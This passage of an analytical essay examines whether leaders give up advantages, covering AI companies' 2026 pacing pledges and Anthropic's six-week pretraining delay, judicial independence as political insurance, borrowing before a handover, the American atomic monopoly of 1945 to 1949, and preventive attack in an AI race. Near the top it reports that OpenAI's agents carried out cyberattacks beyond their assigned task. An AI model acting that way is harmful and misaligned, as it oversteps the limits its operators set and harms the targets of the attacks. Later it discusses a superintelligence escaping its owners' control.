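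In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar request in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. The cyberattacks count somewhat against Tan's prediction about limited disasters, since at least this disaster led a competitor to argue for restraint.

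Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek an understanding with China. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he agreed about pacing and would match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

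Altman's pledge did little to lower OpenAI's rank, because evaluators who watch a company do not slow it down much, so the pledge is weak evidence of willingness to give up a lead. Evaluators could still be useful, because each company needs to know whether the others are keeping to an agreement. But they would need to report their findings to the other companies, or to somebody those companies trust, and not only to the company they watch.

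Sceptics noticed that the calls for restraint came from those in the lead. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, observes that two American companies dominated the most advanced work and that China was too far behind for pacing to threaten the West's position. Amodei wanted to preserve that lead by restricting the advanced chips that China can buy. A slowdown that preserves the existing order benefits whoever is at the top, and Chinese state media dismissed the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei seems to want.

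The call for pacing did not bring an immediate slowdown either. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (5 November 2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

At the end of that month, however, Anthropic delayed its own work without waiting for anyone else. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than a hundred other employees. It would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office*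 (2026), it also barred any newly trained model that advances the frontier from working on future models for 14 days, except on safety, and paused the general release of new frontier models.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that a leading company will accept some risk to its rank. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up about half its lead. But smaller research projects continued and made up for part of the delay. Anthropic also had no immediate need for money, since it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market less than two weeks before the announcement.

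Amodei rejects the reasoning behind the saviour premium, that Anthropic must build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices, partly to attract employees who care about them. He acknowledges that this works better for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. He still thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race as well as to be careful. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

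The other leading companies responded differently. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems should exceed human intelligence. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had already published figures on its progress in pretraining, called on others to do the same, and suggested using such figures to measure the pace of development. Google had released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei does not expect voluntary restraint to spread far enough, and he wants Congress to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

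## Governments that fear losing office

Companies developing AI have had few chances to show whether they would give up a lead, but democratic governments risk losing power at every election. A government that expects to lose can leave the courts alone as insurance, so that judges will protect it in opposition. It can also seize power by using the courts to stay in office. Political scientists have compared these responses mainly by studying judicial independence, which is judges' freedom to decide cases without pressure from politicians or anyone else.

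### Independent courts as insurance

In *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, Ramseyer (1994) tried to explain why politicians who could control judges would leave them alone. Independent judges limit what a government can do today, but they also make it harder for the next government to scrap its policies. A party that expects to spend half its time in opposition may accept those limits in return for that protection. A party has no such reason to accept them if it expects to win every election or expects elections to stop.

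Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) had good reason to expect to win elections. It governed from 1955 to 1993, and its prime ministers appointed the chief justices, who controlled the postings and pay of lower-court judges. Ramseyer and Rasmusen found that judges' careers suffered if they declared the armed forces unconstitutional, rejected electoral districts that favoured the LDP or often issued injunctions against the national government. Among the roughly 500 judges who joined the courts between 1959 and 1968, left-wing judges also rose more slowly than conservatives.

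Ramseyer's later account is milder. In *The Japanese Judiciary* (2019), he describes the courts as largely honest and meritocratic, and suggests that politicians saw little need to intervene because of the kind of people who chose to become judges. A government that puts no visible pressure on judges may respect their independence, or the judges may already be doing what it wants.

In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg extended the insurance argument to constitutional courts, which can strike down laws, by comparing South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia. When South Korean politicians negotiated a new constitution in 1987, three of them had a real chance of becoming president. Roh Tae-woo won with 37 per cent of the vote, against 28 and 27 per cent for his main rivals. Their constitution created a strong court that citizens can complain to directly. In Mongolia, the former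 communist party dominated the drafting, and parliament kept the power to reject some of the court's initial rulings. Taiwan also had a dominant party, and its constitutional court gained influence only gradually.

In 1996 Korea's Constitutional Court upheld a special law that let prosecutors charge former president Roh Tae-woo over his part in the 1979 military coup, and another court gave him a long prison sentence. Independent judges can protect a former president from invented charges, but they offer much less protection to one who has committed serious crimes.

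According to Jodi Finkel, Mexico's ruling party strengthened the Supreme Court in 1994 because it feared losing power. The party lost the presidency in 2000, after holding it for 71 years. Matthew Stephenson studied 159 countries and concluded that independent courts last only where elections are competitive and politicians care about the future.

Much of this evidence concerns the highest courts and the laws that govern them, but a government can pass a good judicial reform and still call a district judge to influence a particular case. The political scientist Maria Popova makes this objection in *Judges and Politicians*, a chapter of her book on Russia and Ukraine, and she tested the insurance argument on such cases.

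### Pressure on courts in close elections

Popova thinks that insurance fails in new democracies. In her 2010 article *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, she argued that a government at risk of losing office has more to gain from obedient judges than a secure one, cares about the outcome of more cases, and finds it no harder to pressure them. If so, the government with the stronger opposition should interfere more.

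In *The Role of Ukrainian and Russian Courts*, another chapter of the book, Popova compared court cases about whether candidates could stand in Ukraine's 2002 parliamentary election and Russia's 2003 one. President Leonid Kuchma's supporters faced a competitive election in Ukraine, while President Vladimir Putin was in a much safer position in Russia. The two countries had similar electoral laws, and each elected 225 members of parliament from single-member districts. Her samples covered nearly 2,000 candidates in each country, with 134 disputes in Ukraine and 118 in Russia.

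She estimated how much a candidate's chance of winning in court depended on supporting the government, after allowing for whether he was a serious contender and how close the race was. Election observers reported that pro-government candidates frequently broke the rules. In the Ukrainian city of Lviv, for example, the local head of the pro-government bloc handed out free coal. Impartial judges should therefore have ruled against pro-government candidates more often than against others.

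In Ukraine, a serious pro-government contender had an 89 per cent chance of winning in court, 27 percentage points higher than a serious opposition contender. In Russia the gap was about 12 points. Among candidates with no realistic hope of a seat, the gap was almost 25 points in Ukraine and about 5 in Russia. On the eve of the Ukrainian election, a court struck an opposition candidate, Valerii Kalchenko, off the ballot. He seems to have been the front-runner for both a seat in parliament and the post of mayor of Kirovohrad.

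The evidence that Ukrainian courts favoured the government is stronger than the evidence that they favoured it more than Russian courts did. In Russia, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 46 to 100 per cent for serious pro-government contenders and 34 to 96 per cent for serious opposition contenders, so the true gap could be as large as Ukraine's. Russian judges also had stronger formal protections, although Popova argues that politicians in both countries routinely got around these protections.

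Putin may also have had less need to use the courts. After the 2003 election, his government changed the rules for registering parties, which effectively removed two democratic parties before the next election. Popova's comparison therefore counts against the idea that fear of losing protects judges, but it does not show that Russia's rulers respected the law because they felt secure in office.

Aydın's *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (2013) compares 97 democracies, using data averaged over 2000 to 2008. It measures judicial independence with a survey in which experts rated their own countries from 0 to 10, and political competition by the gap in seats between the two largest parties or blocs. It separates advanced democracies from developing ones with a measure based on freedom of expression and association, and on personal rights.

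The statistical model predicts that as competition rises from its lowest to its highest level, judicial independence rises from about 4 to 7 points in a typical advanced democracy and falls from about 6 to 2 in a developing one. The positive effect is statistically significant only near the top of the democracy scale, and the negative effect only near the bottom. The data show no clear effect for countries in between.

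The predicted changes are probably less reliable than they look. Only 13 of the 97 countries scored below the midpoint of the competition scale, so the estimates for uncompetitive democracies rest on few cases. The study also compares countries with each other rather than tracking what happens within a country as competition increases. Aydın acknowledges that independent courts may themselves make elections more competitive. But the pattern agrees with Popova's comparison. In *Examining the Development of Judicial Independence*, Gibler, Randazzo and Reid also accept that the insurance argument explains little until a country has become democratic.

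Capturing a court can backfire, as one of Aydın's examples shows. In 2004, after opposition politicians tried to start impeachment proceedings against President Lucio Gutiérrez of Ecuador, he and his allies in Congress dismissed 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges and chose replacements. The new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, crowds rioted, and Congress removed Gutiérrez from office.

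### Why competition can have opposite effects

A hypothetical example helps separate the assumptions behind these findings. The party in office can respect the courts or capture them. If it captures them, its rival will do the same whenever the rival governs. With independent courts, a term in office is worth 0.8 to a party and a term in opposition is worth 0.4. With captured courts, those values are 1 and 0.

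Capturing the courts therefore gains the incumbent 0.2 this term. Suppose all later terms together count four times as much as this one. The incumbent should respect the courts only if doing so raises the value of an average later term by at least 0.05.

| What the incumbent expects | Later terms if it respects the courts | Later terms if it captures them | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To govern half the time | 0.60 | 0.50 | Respect |
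| To govern 80% of the time | 0.72 | 0.80 | Capture |
| To govern half the time, or 60% with captured courts | 0.60 | 0.60 | Capture |
| The same odds, but captured courts punish losers, at a cost of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | Respect |
| The same odds and cost, but winners punish losers whatever judges say | 0.35 | 0.40 | Capture |

Ramseyer's argument holds if elections are competitive and the courts do not affect who wins them. A party that expects to govern 80 per cent of the time, as the LDP might have done, has too little to fear from being in opposition to leave the courts independent. Even when elections are competitive, an incumbent does better by capturing the courts if this raises its share of later terms from 50 to just 60 per cent.

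This effect is more plausible in a new democracy. Popova explains that many parties there depend on a single leader, a few rich donors and perhaps one newspaper, so a handful of rulings can ruin them. An established party with thousands of donors and local branches is much harder to destroy in court. Voters in an established democracy are also more likely to hear about interference and punish it, which gives the government another reason not to interfere.

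The risk of punishment after losing office can strengthen a ruler's motive to support independent courts or his motive to hold on to power by any means. Epperly, in *Political Competition and Judicial Independence in Non-Democracies*, argues that electoral competition should matter more for judicial independence outside democracies, because losing office there is much riskier. This is reasonable if judges can protect a former ruler. If his successor will jail him whatever they decide, he has more reason to stay in office by any means. The difference between the last two rows of the table comes entirely from whether the courts can bind the winner.

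Politicians in a new democracy have little reason to be confident that the courts can protect them. In Popova's account, nobody knows who will win, whether officials will count the votes honestly, or whether there will be another election at all. Politicians then care less about the future, so they place less value on the insurance that independent courts provide. Suppose the courts have no effect on elections, and all later terms together count only as much as the present one. Even an incumbent who expects to govern half the time would then capture the courts.

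The insurance also depends on the rival's prospects. A party that expects to govern only 20 per cent of the time most needs independent judges, but its opponent expects to govern the other 80 per cent and would rather control them. The insurance therefore works only if each party thinks the other might lose too. Popova notes that politicians without this confidence sometimes protect themselves by collecting compromising material about their opponents. That can deter a prosecution without help from judges, but it protects only the politicians who hold the material.

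People who interfere with the courts may also risk punishment. *Electoral Uncertainty and Judicial Dependence*, a study of Ukraine, attributes the pressure on judges there to the high stakes of winning elections and the low probability that officials would be punished for applying that pressure. This combination is particularly bad for judicial independence because politicians who have a lot to lose in an election can cheat to win it with little risk.

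### Borrowing before a handover

A government that expects to lose office can constrain its successor by borrowing. In *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt* (1990), Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini model governments that disagree about which public goods to buy. Each can borrow to pay for what it wants and leave its successor to repay the debt by cutting programmes the successor prefers. In the model, governments borrow more when they disagree more and when they are less likely to win re-election.

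Suppose one party cares only about schools and the other only about the army. There are two terms, each with tax revenue of 1. The government can borrow without interest in the first term, but whoever governs in the second must repay everything. The schools party's utility in each term is the square root of the amount spent on schools. If that party holds office in the first term and is certain of re-election, it balances the budget. With a 90 per cent chance of re-election it borrows about 0.10, and with a 50 per cent chance it borrows 0.60, leaving 0.40 for the second term.

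Tabellini and Alesina (1988), in *Voting on the Budget Deficit*, find the same temptation when voters choose the deficit directly. They also find that everybody would want a balanced budget if they had to choose before knowing how the majority would spend the money, as the theory of the veil of uncertainty predicts. In the example, a party with an even chance of governing in either term would prefer no borrowing.

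But once a majority controls this year's budget, it would like a balanced-budget rule to bind only later majorities. The future is just as uncertain as before, but the majority can now spend some money before it learns who will govern next. Tabellini and Alesina conclude that the rule would last only if repealing it required more than a simple majority, which might also prevent a government from borrowing in an emergency.

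A very risk-averse majority can prefer saving to borrowing if the next majority will still buy some of what the present one wants. Saving then acts as insurance, because the next majority will spend part of the extra money on things both majorities value. Tabellini and Alesina's condition implies that a majority with square-root utility still borrows, one with logarithmic utility balances the budget, and a more risk-averse one saves.

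### How alternation can sustain restraint

In *Power Fluctuations and Political Economy* (2011), Daron Acemoglu, Mikhail Golosov and Aleh Tsyvinski concluded that frequent turnover can help rival groups compromise. In their model, the group in power decides how to divide what everybody produces. It can take as much as it likes, but doing so ends any compromise with the other groups. If the groups are patient enough, an efficient compromise can last indefinitely. More such compromises are possible when power changes hands often, because a group that breaks one will soon lose power to others who can take as much as they like.

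If the groups are impatient, some waste remains. The compromise may then include taxes that discourage people outside the ruling group from working. These taxes make everyone poorer, but they leave the rulers less to take, which makes them more willing to keep the agreement.

Alesina and Tabellini's governments behave differently because they do not reward each other's restraint or punish each other's excess. A government that refuses to borrow leaves more money for its opponent. In the model with changing groups, the prospect of losing power encourages compromise because today's rulers know that the others will treat them according to what they do now.

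Gretchen Helmke, Mary Kroeger and Jack Paine studied the limits of such retaliation in *Democracy by Deterrence* (2022). They look at parties that legally tilt elections, such as by redrawing districts or making it harder for their opponents' supporters to vote. Each party may hold back because it expects the other to respond in kind, but the threat is credible only if the law leaves both parties enough room to retaliate.

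Suppose each party could gain ten seats by redrawing the districts it controls. If both did so, their gains would cancel out, and voters would trust elections less. If the law lets one party gain ten seats but its rival only three, the first party still has a net gain of seven after its rival retaliates. A law that restrains one side much more than the other can therefore make parties more likely to tilt the rules, even if it prevents some of the worst abuses.

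American parties did not deter each other in 2025. In August, Texas redrew its congressional map to try to give Republicans five more seats, although California's governor had threatened to retaliate. In November, California's voters approved a map intended to give Democrats about as many. Democrats could match Texas in California, but some other states they run leave redistricting to independent commissions, which limited the party's national response.

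### When there is no next election

Mexico's former ruling party won back the presidency in 2012, twelve years after losing it. Most of the arguments for restraint depend on some prospect of power changing hands like this. In the example about courts, a party that expects to govern forever gets 0.8 a term by respecting them and 1 by capturing them, so it captures them however much it cares about the future. The winner of a contest for a decisive strategic advantage would be in the same position, as would a government that used AI to stage a successful coup.

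A government can have a reason to seize power even without repeated elections, as long as it can use its power before a handover and make the effects last. In the two-term example about schools and the army, a single possible handover is enough to make the government borrow. The evidence on entrenchment therefore applies to a single, final contest more easily than the evidence on insurance does, although a budget deficit is a much milder form of seizure than an attack.

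Insurance could still work in a final contest if somebody other than the winner enforced it. After an election, judges, voters, the army or, in Gutiérrez's case, Congress might do so. Two countries competing for a decisive lead in AI have nobody above them to enforce it. Competing companies have their governments, as long as those governments remain strong enough to enforce the rules against whichever company wins.

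For now, an AI company that falls behind in the spring may lead again in the autumn. While that lasts, each company has some reason to support common safety rules, much as parties that alternate in office have a reason to respect the courts. That reason weakens if companies come to believe that the next lead will be permanent, because the company that gains it would no longer need protection from the others.

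## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after it bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders expected to lose that advantage. They could attack, or threaten to attack, the Soviet Union before it built its own bombs, give up the monopoly in return for international control of atomic energy, or wait. According to the political scientist Levy, crossing the nuclear threshold is the clearest example of a shift in power likely to provoke preventive action. If expected decline were enough to cause an attack, we would expect the United States to have attacked the Soviet Union in these years.

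### How long would the monopoly last?

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. American officials disagreed about how long the American monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime research, estimated in 1944 that a technically advanced country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty years.

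In March 1946 all three signed the letter that introduced the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, who led its board of consultants. The signatories seriously doubted that any country except Britain and Canada could build a bomb within five years. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, the consultants (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) declined to give a firm date because they did not know what a rival already knew or planned. As late as July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

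An official who believed Groves's longer estimate of how long the American lead would last had little reason to act yet. One who believed Bush and Conant's shorter estimate had to decide how to use the lead while it lasted, but that estimate could support either seizing power or sharing it. Barnard and colleagues thought it supported sharing. They pointed out that atomic bombs favour surprise attack, and that the United States would be at a disadvantage once others had bombs too, because of its political institutions and its reluctance to start wars. This is the insurance argument applied to a leader that expects to lose its lead.

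### The case for attacking or threatening

Some military officers drew the opposite conclusion. General Orvil Anderson, who helped write the official survey of American bombing in the Second World War, argued that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first is self-defence. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes how similar ideas reached the White House. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, an evaluation board recommended that the United States redefine aggression and be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage.

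The Joint Chiefs of Staff forwarded the board's report to Truman with these passages in brackets and told him the choice was political. Defense Secretary James Forrestal explained that the proposal would make it the President's duty, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Some of this was closer to preemption, though Gentile calls all of it preventive war. A rule that permits a strike when an attack seems to be coming is much narrower than Anderson's, which would have permitted one as soon as the Soviet Union started building bombs.

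The philosopher Bertrand Russell is the most famous supposed advocate of preventive war, though people still dispute what he advocated. In October 1945 he proposed that the United States lead a confederation with its own armed forces. He wrote that if the Soviet Union refused to join after being given time to consider, war would be justified and a pretext would not be hard to find. Blitz argues in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* that Russell wanted to threaten war to get the Soviet government to accept international control, and did not call for an immediate attack.

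The dispute centres on a talk at Westminster School in London in November 1948. Russell compared a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb, a much more destructive war afterwards, and surrender. He preferred the first. Nigel Lawson, a pupil in the audience who later became Britain's finance minister, remembered this as a call to attack. Blitz points out that Russell was discussing what would follow if Soviet policy did not change, and that he would have preferred a peaceful agreement to all three.

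Blitz is right about the wording, but the difference was smaller than he suggests. In another article that year, Russell wrote that he did not think anybody could persuade the Soviet leaders that they would lose, and that he therefore expected war. If he expected the threat to fail, he was recommending a policy that would probably end in war. His own accounts do not settle the matter. The Bertrand Russell Research Centre lists a letter of September 1945 in which he called preventive war the only way to save the world, but said he would never advocate it. He denied for years that he had advocated it, but in 1959, according to The Spectator (1996), he told a BBC interviewer that it was "entirely true" that he had.

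The mathematician John von Neumann attached no such conditions. He reportedly said, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" *Life* magazine published the remark in February 1957, just after his death, so it is second-hand. Other writers date it to 1950, so he probably said it after the monopoly ended.

The best-known public appeals for preventive war also came late, after the Soviet test had let officials see a decline they had previously only forecast. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said the country should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon afterwards, and the Air Force removed him as head of its war college. In *A "Wasting Asset"*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg traced how worry about a shrinking nuclear lead affected American strategy from 1949 to 1954.

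### What the United States offered to share

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants first considered a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but unanimously rejected it. Much of the work needed to produce atomic power is also needed to produce a bomb. By one estimate, it would take 300 inspectors to guard against cheating at a single diffusion plant, a factory that separates the uranium used in bombs. They would need to know as much as the people running the plant, and few first-rate scientists would want to spend their careers as police. More inspectors would also not have removed the security dilemma described earlier, in which even a government that meant to comply might start a secret programme because it suspected others of having one.

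The consultants therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could still do safer work, such as most research, under licence. As Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, this would simplify verification, because any government with its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, whatever it used the plant for. The Authority would also spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and could use the ones on theirs.

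Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), added swift and certain punishment for violations such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence. The plan would also have removed the power to veto such punishment, which the UN Charter gave to each of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the Soviet Union.

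Baruch thought there would be no time for debate. He said that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but that once the Authority had built plants around the world, a country that seized one might have a bomb in twelve months or less. The plan would give the world a warning but also shorten the time a rival needed to build a bomb.

### Who would be exposed first

Neither government could give up everything at once, so the order of the steps determined who would be vulnerable if the agreement collapsed. The plan fixed the general sequence but left the exact timetable to negotiation.

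| Stage | What the United States gives up | What the Soviet Union gives up | If the agreement then collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Some secret theory | Nothing yet | A Soviet programme might save up to a year |
| Control of raw materials | Control of its uranium, and most remaining scientific secrets | Control of its uranium, and the secrecy of its mines | The United States still has bombs, and outsiders know far more about Soviet resources |
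| Control of production | Control of its plants, and its industrial know-how | Any plants of its own | The largest plants are still on American soil |
| Full operation | Its bombs, and finally the knowledge of how to build them | Nothing further | Either country could seize the plants on its territory |

Barnard and colleagues told American readers that their country would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down at any point in the transition. The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start. That reassurance was important at home, but Soviet officials could read it too. They would have had to give up any independent programme and let foreigners survey their uranium while the United States still had the only bombs.

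The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that Gromyko wanted an agreement to ban making or using atomic weapons and to destroy existing stocks. The United States would then have destroyed its bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union was not secretly building its own. Baruch had already said that a country would need more than words before it gave up a winning weapon.

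On 24 July 1946 Gromyko rejected the American plan. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, emphasises that the Authority would have decided by majority vote, outside the control of the Security Council, and that the United States could count on a majority. This was a serious objection because the plan would proceed in stages, and Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes terms under which the UN Atomic Energy Commission would decide when to move to the next one. A majority friendly to the United States could have kept the Soviet Union open to inspection, and the American bombs in place, for as long as it liked.

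The veto was probably less important than either side made it seem. Delegates privately called Baruch's clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *International Faces to the Sun*. Punishing the Soviet Union for a serious violation would have meant going to war with it, whether or not it had been allowed to vote. At the end of December the commission approved the main American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

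A fairer order might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* introduces Soviet documents showing that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin may have refused because the plan would have left his country exposed, or because he wanted the bomb whatever terms were offered. These motives are hard to separate, because a government that fears a rival's monopoly has good reason to want its own weapon.

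### Why no attack followed

An American attack on the Soviet Union would not have been quick or decisive. The United States had about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Early American war plans assumed a withdrawal from the continent, though by 1948 the planners hoped to hold the Soviets at the Rhine.

According to Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country. The bombs would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of its industry, but might make its people more determined to fight. *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Blackwell's review of George Quester's book on the monopoly, reports Quester's view that a preventive war would have been far from a permanent solution to the problem of nuclear weapons. For the solution to last, the victors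 would have had to keep a huge defeated country from trying again to build them.

The small arsenal also gave hawks a reason to wait. The online discussion *USA Declares Nuclear Monopoly After WWII* quotes Quester's observation that people who most feared the Soviet Union, and thought war inevitable, had reason to delay any threat until the United States had more bombs. American power would eventually decline, but until then it was growing every month. The best time to attack would have been just before the Soviet Union could strike back, which anyone who trusted the 1953 estimate would have thought was still years away. Military studies also predicted that the Soviets would avoid a major war for several years, so waiting seemed fairly safe.

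Quester puts more weight on morality, arguing that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. Truman wrote in his memoirs that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that this remark reflects later ideas about deterrence, and that planners in the 1940s were preparing to win an atomic war. Truman had ordered the bombing of two Japanese cities, and his generals had plans to bomb many Soviet ones. Few of these men refused to consider killing civilians in a war that somebody else had started, so their objection was to striking first.

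Public opinion also discouraged preventive war. Gentile finds that officials were often cryptic when they discussed it because it offended the popular belief that America never strikes first. But this does not show that the public would have stopped a determined president. *NSC 68*, the National Security Council strategy paper that Truman's advisers completed in April 1950, says that Americans would probably rally behind the war effort even after an American surprise attack.

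### Expected decline after the Soviet test

NSC 68 is the better test of whether the United States had held back because it expected a long lead, since by then it no longer expected one. NSC 68 predicted that the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years. The United States had nearly 300 bombs by June 1950 and the Soviet Union had only a few, so the American advantage was large but expected to shrink.

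The National Security Council considered four courses: existing policy, isolation, war and a much faster military build-up. Its staff rejected preventive war partly because responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and many people at home and abroad would doubt that the war was just. They did not think atomic attacks alone would force the Soviet government to surrender. They expected the Soviets to occupy Western Europe during such a war and kill their opponents there, which would make it hard to build a decent international order even if the United States won. They recommended the build-up, a form of racing. Truman approved it later that year, after the Korean War had begun.

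The case is therefore good evidence that a leading state can expect a large decline, know roughly when it will come, and still not attack. It is weaker evidence against the condition for war set out earlier, because that condition also requires a good chance of winning with bearable losses, and American planners did not think they had one. The case also can't show how much the moral objection would have restrained them on its own, because the military assessment weighed against attacking throughout. Separating the two would require a case in which the leading state could disarm its rival quickly, without a land war and without killing millions.

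## Would AI rivals strike or consolidate?

American planners in 1949 did not believe they could disarm the Soviet Union quickly. Some people expect advanced AI to make it possible to disarm a rival quickly, by giving its owner new weapons or a way to find and destroy the rival's. A government that fell behind might then be helpless, and one that got ahead might keep its lead for good. The government that was behind would have a motive to seize power before its rival finished developing the AI, and the leader would have a motive to do so while it was still ahead.

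### Which beliefs make an attack more likely?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examine whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states to go to war, to secure its advantages or deny them to rivals. The table applies the four variables in their framework to a race between two countries.

| Variable | What a government would ask about AGI |
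|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | How large, fast and lasting would the winner's lead be? |
| The effectiveness of preventive action | Would an attack stop the rival's programme or only delay it? |
| The cost of preventive action | How much damage would retaliation do, and could a limited attack become a general war? |
| The expectation of conflict | Once the rival is stronger, will it attack us or make extreme demands? |

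The earlier condition for war includes the shift in power, the chance of success and the losses from fighting. It leaves out the expectation of conflict because it assumes that a stronger side always takes as much as it can. A government that expects its rival to be a fairly mild leader has less to fear from decline than the condition implies.

According to the study, an attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. Clark (2025) quotes this conclusion in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders.

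These beliefs reinforce one another. Suppose two countries are six months apart. If AI capabilities double every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable, so explosive growth can turn a small lead into a huge one. Decisive military advantages would let the leader dictate terms. Rapid change would leave the follower little time to catch up or negotiate, and a lasting lead would leave it no hope of winning later.

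The danger falls if any of these beliefs is missing. Clark emphasises how quickly AI spreads through an economy and its armed forces. If the spread takes years, as it has with most technologies, a government that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to attack.

The final version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* analyses three scenarios for preventive military action. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

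A state with a monopoly on AGI can have about as strong a motive for war as a follower without it, even though the follower has more to fear. Suppose the future counts ten times as much as the present. The follower thinks its chance of winning a war is 40 per cent now and 10 per cent later. The monopolist thinks its chance is 80 per cent now and 50 per cent once the follower has AGI too. Both expect to lose 30 percentage points by waiting. Under the condition for war, the follower should attack if the total losses from war are below 2.4 times the present period's benefits, and the monopolist should attack if they are below 2.8 times.

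The larger difference is probably in how much each expects to lose in a war. A follower would be attacking a nuclear-armed leader with ordinary weapons. If it expects losses of 5, it will not attack. A state with AGI may believe that its new technology would protect it from retaliation and reduce its losses to 2, and if so, it will attack. It also knows what AGI can do because it already has it, whereas the follower would have to risk war based on a forecast.

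The American atomic monopoly is the closest historical parallel, and the United States did not attack to preserve it. Burdette and Demelash's finding is compatible with that case because it concerns relative likelihood, but it is still a judgement about a situation no government has faced.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

One proposal for keeping the peace relies on governments' willingness to interfere with a rival's AI programme without going to war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

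Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival's superintelligence could threaten other states' survival. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Other states will therefore try to disable the project before it succeeds, by anything from covert interference to physical damage. Each government knows this, so none tries to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues combine this deterrent with efforts to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and to remain competitive in AI.

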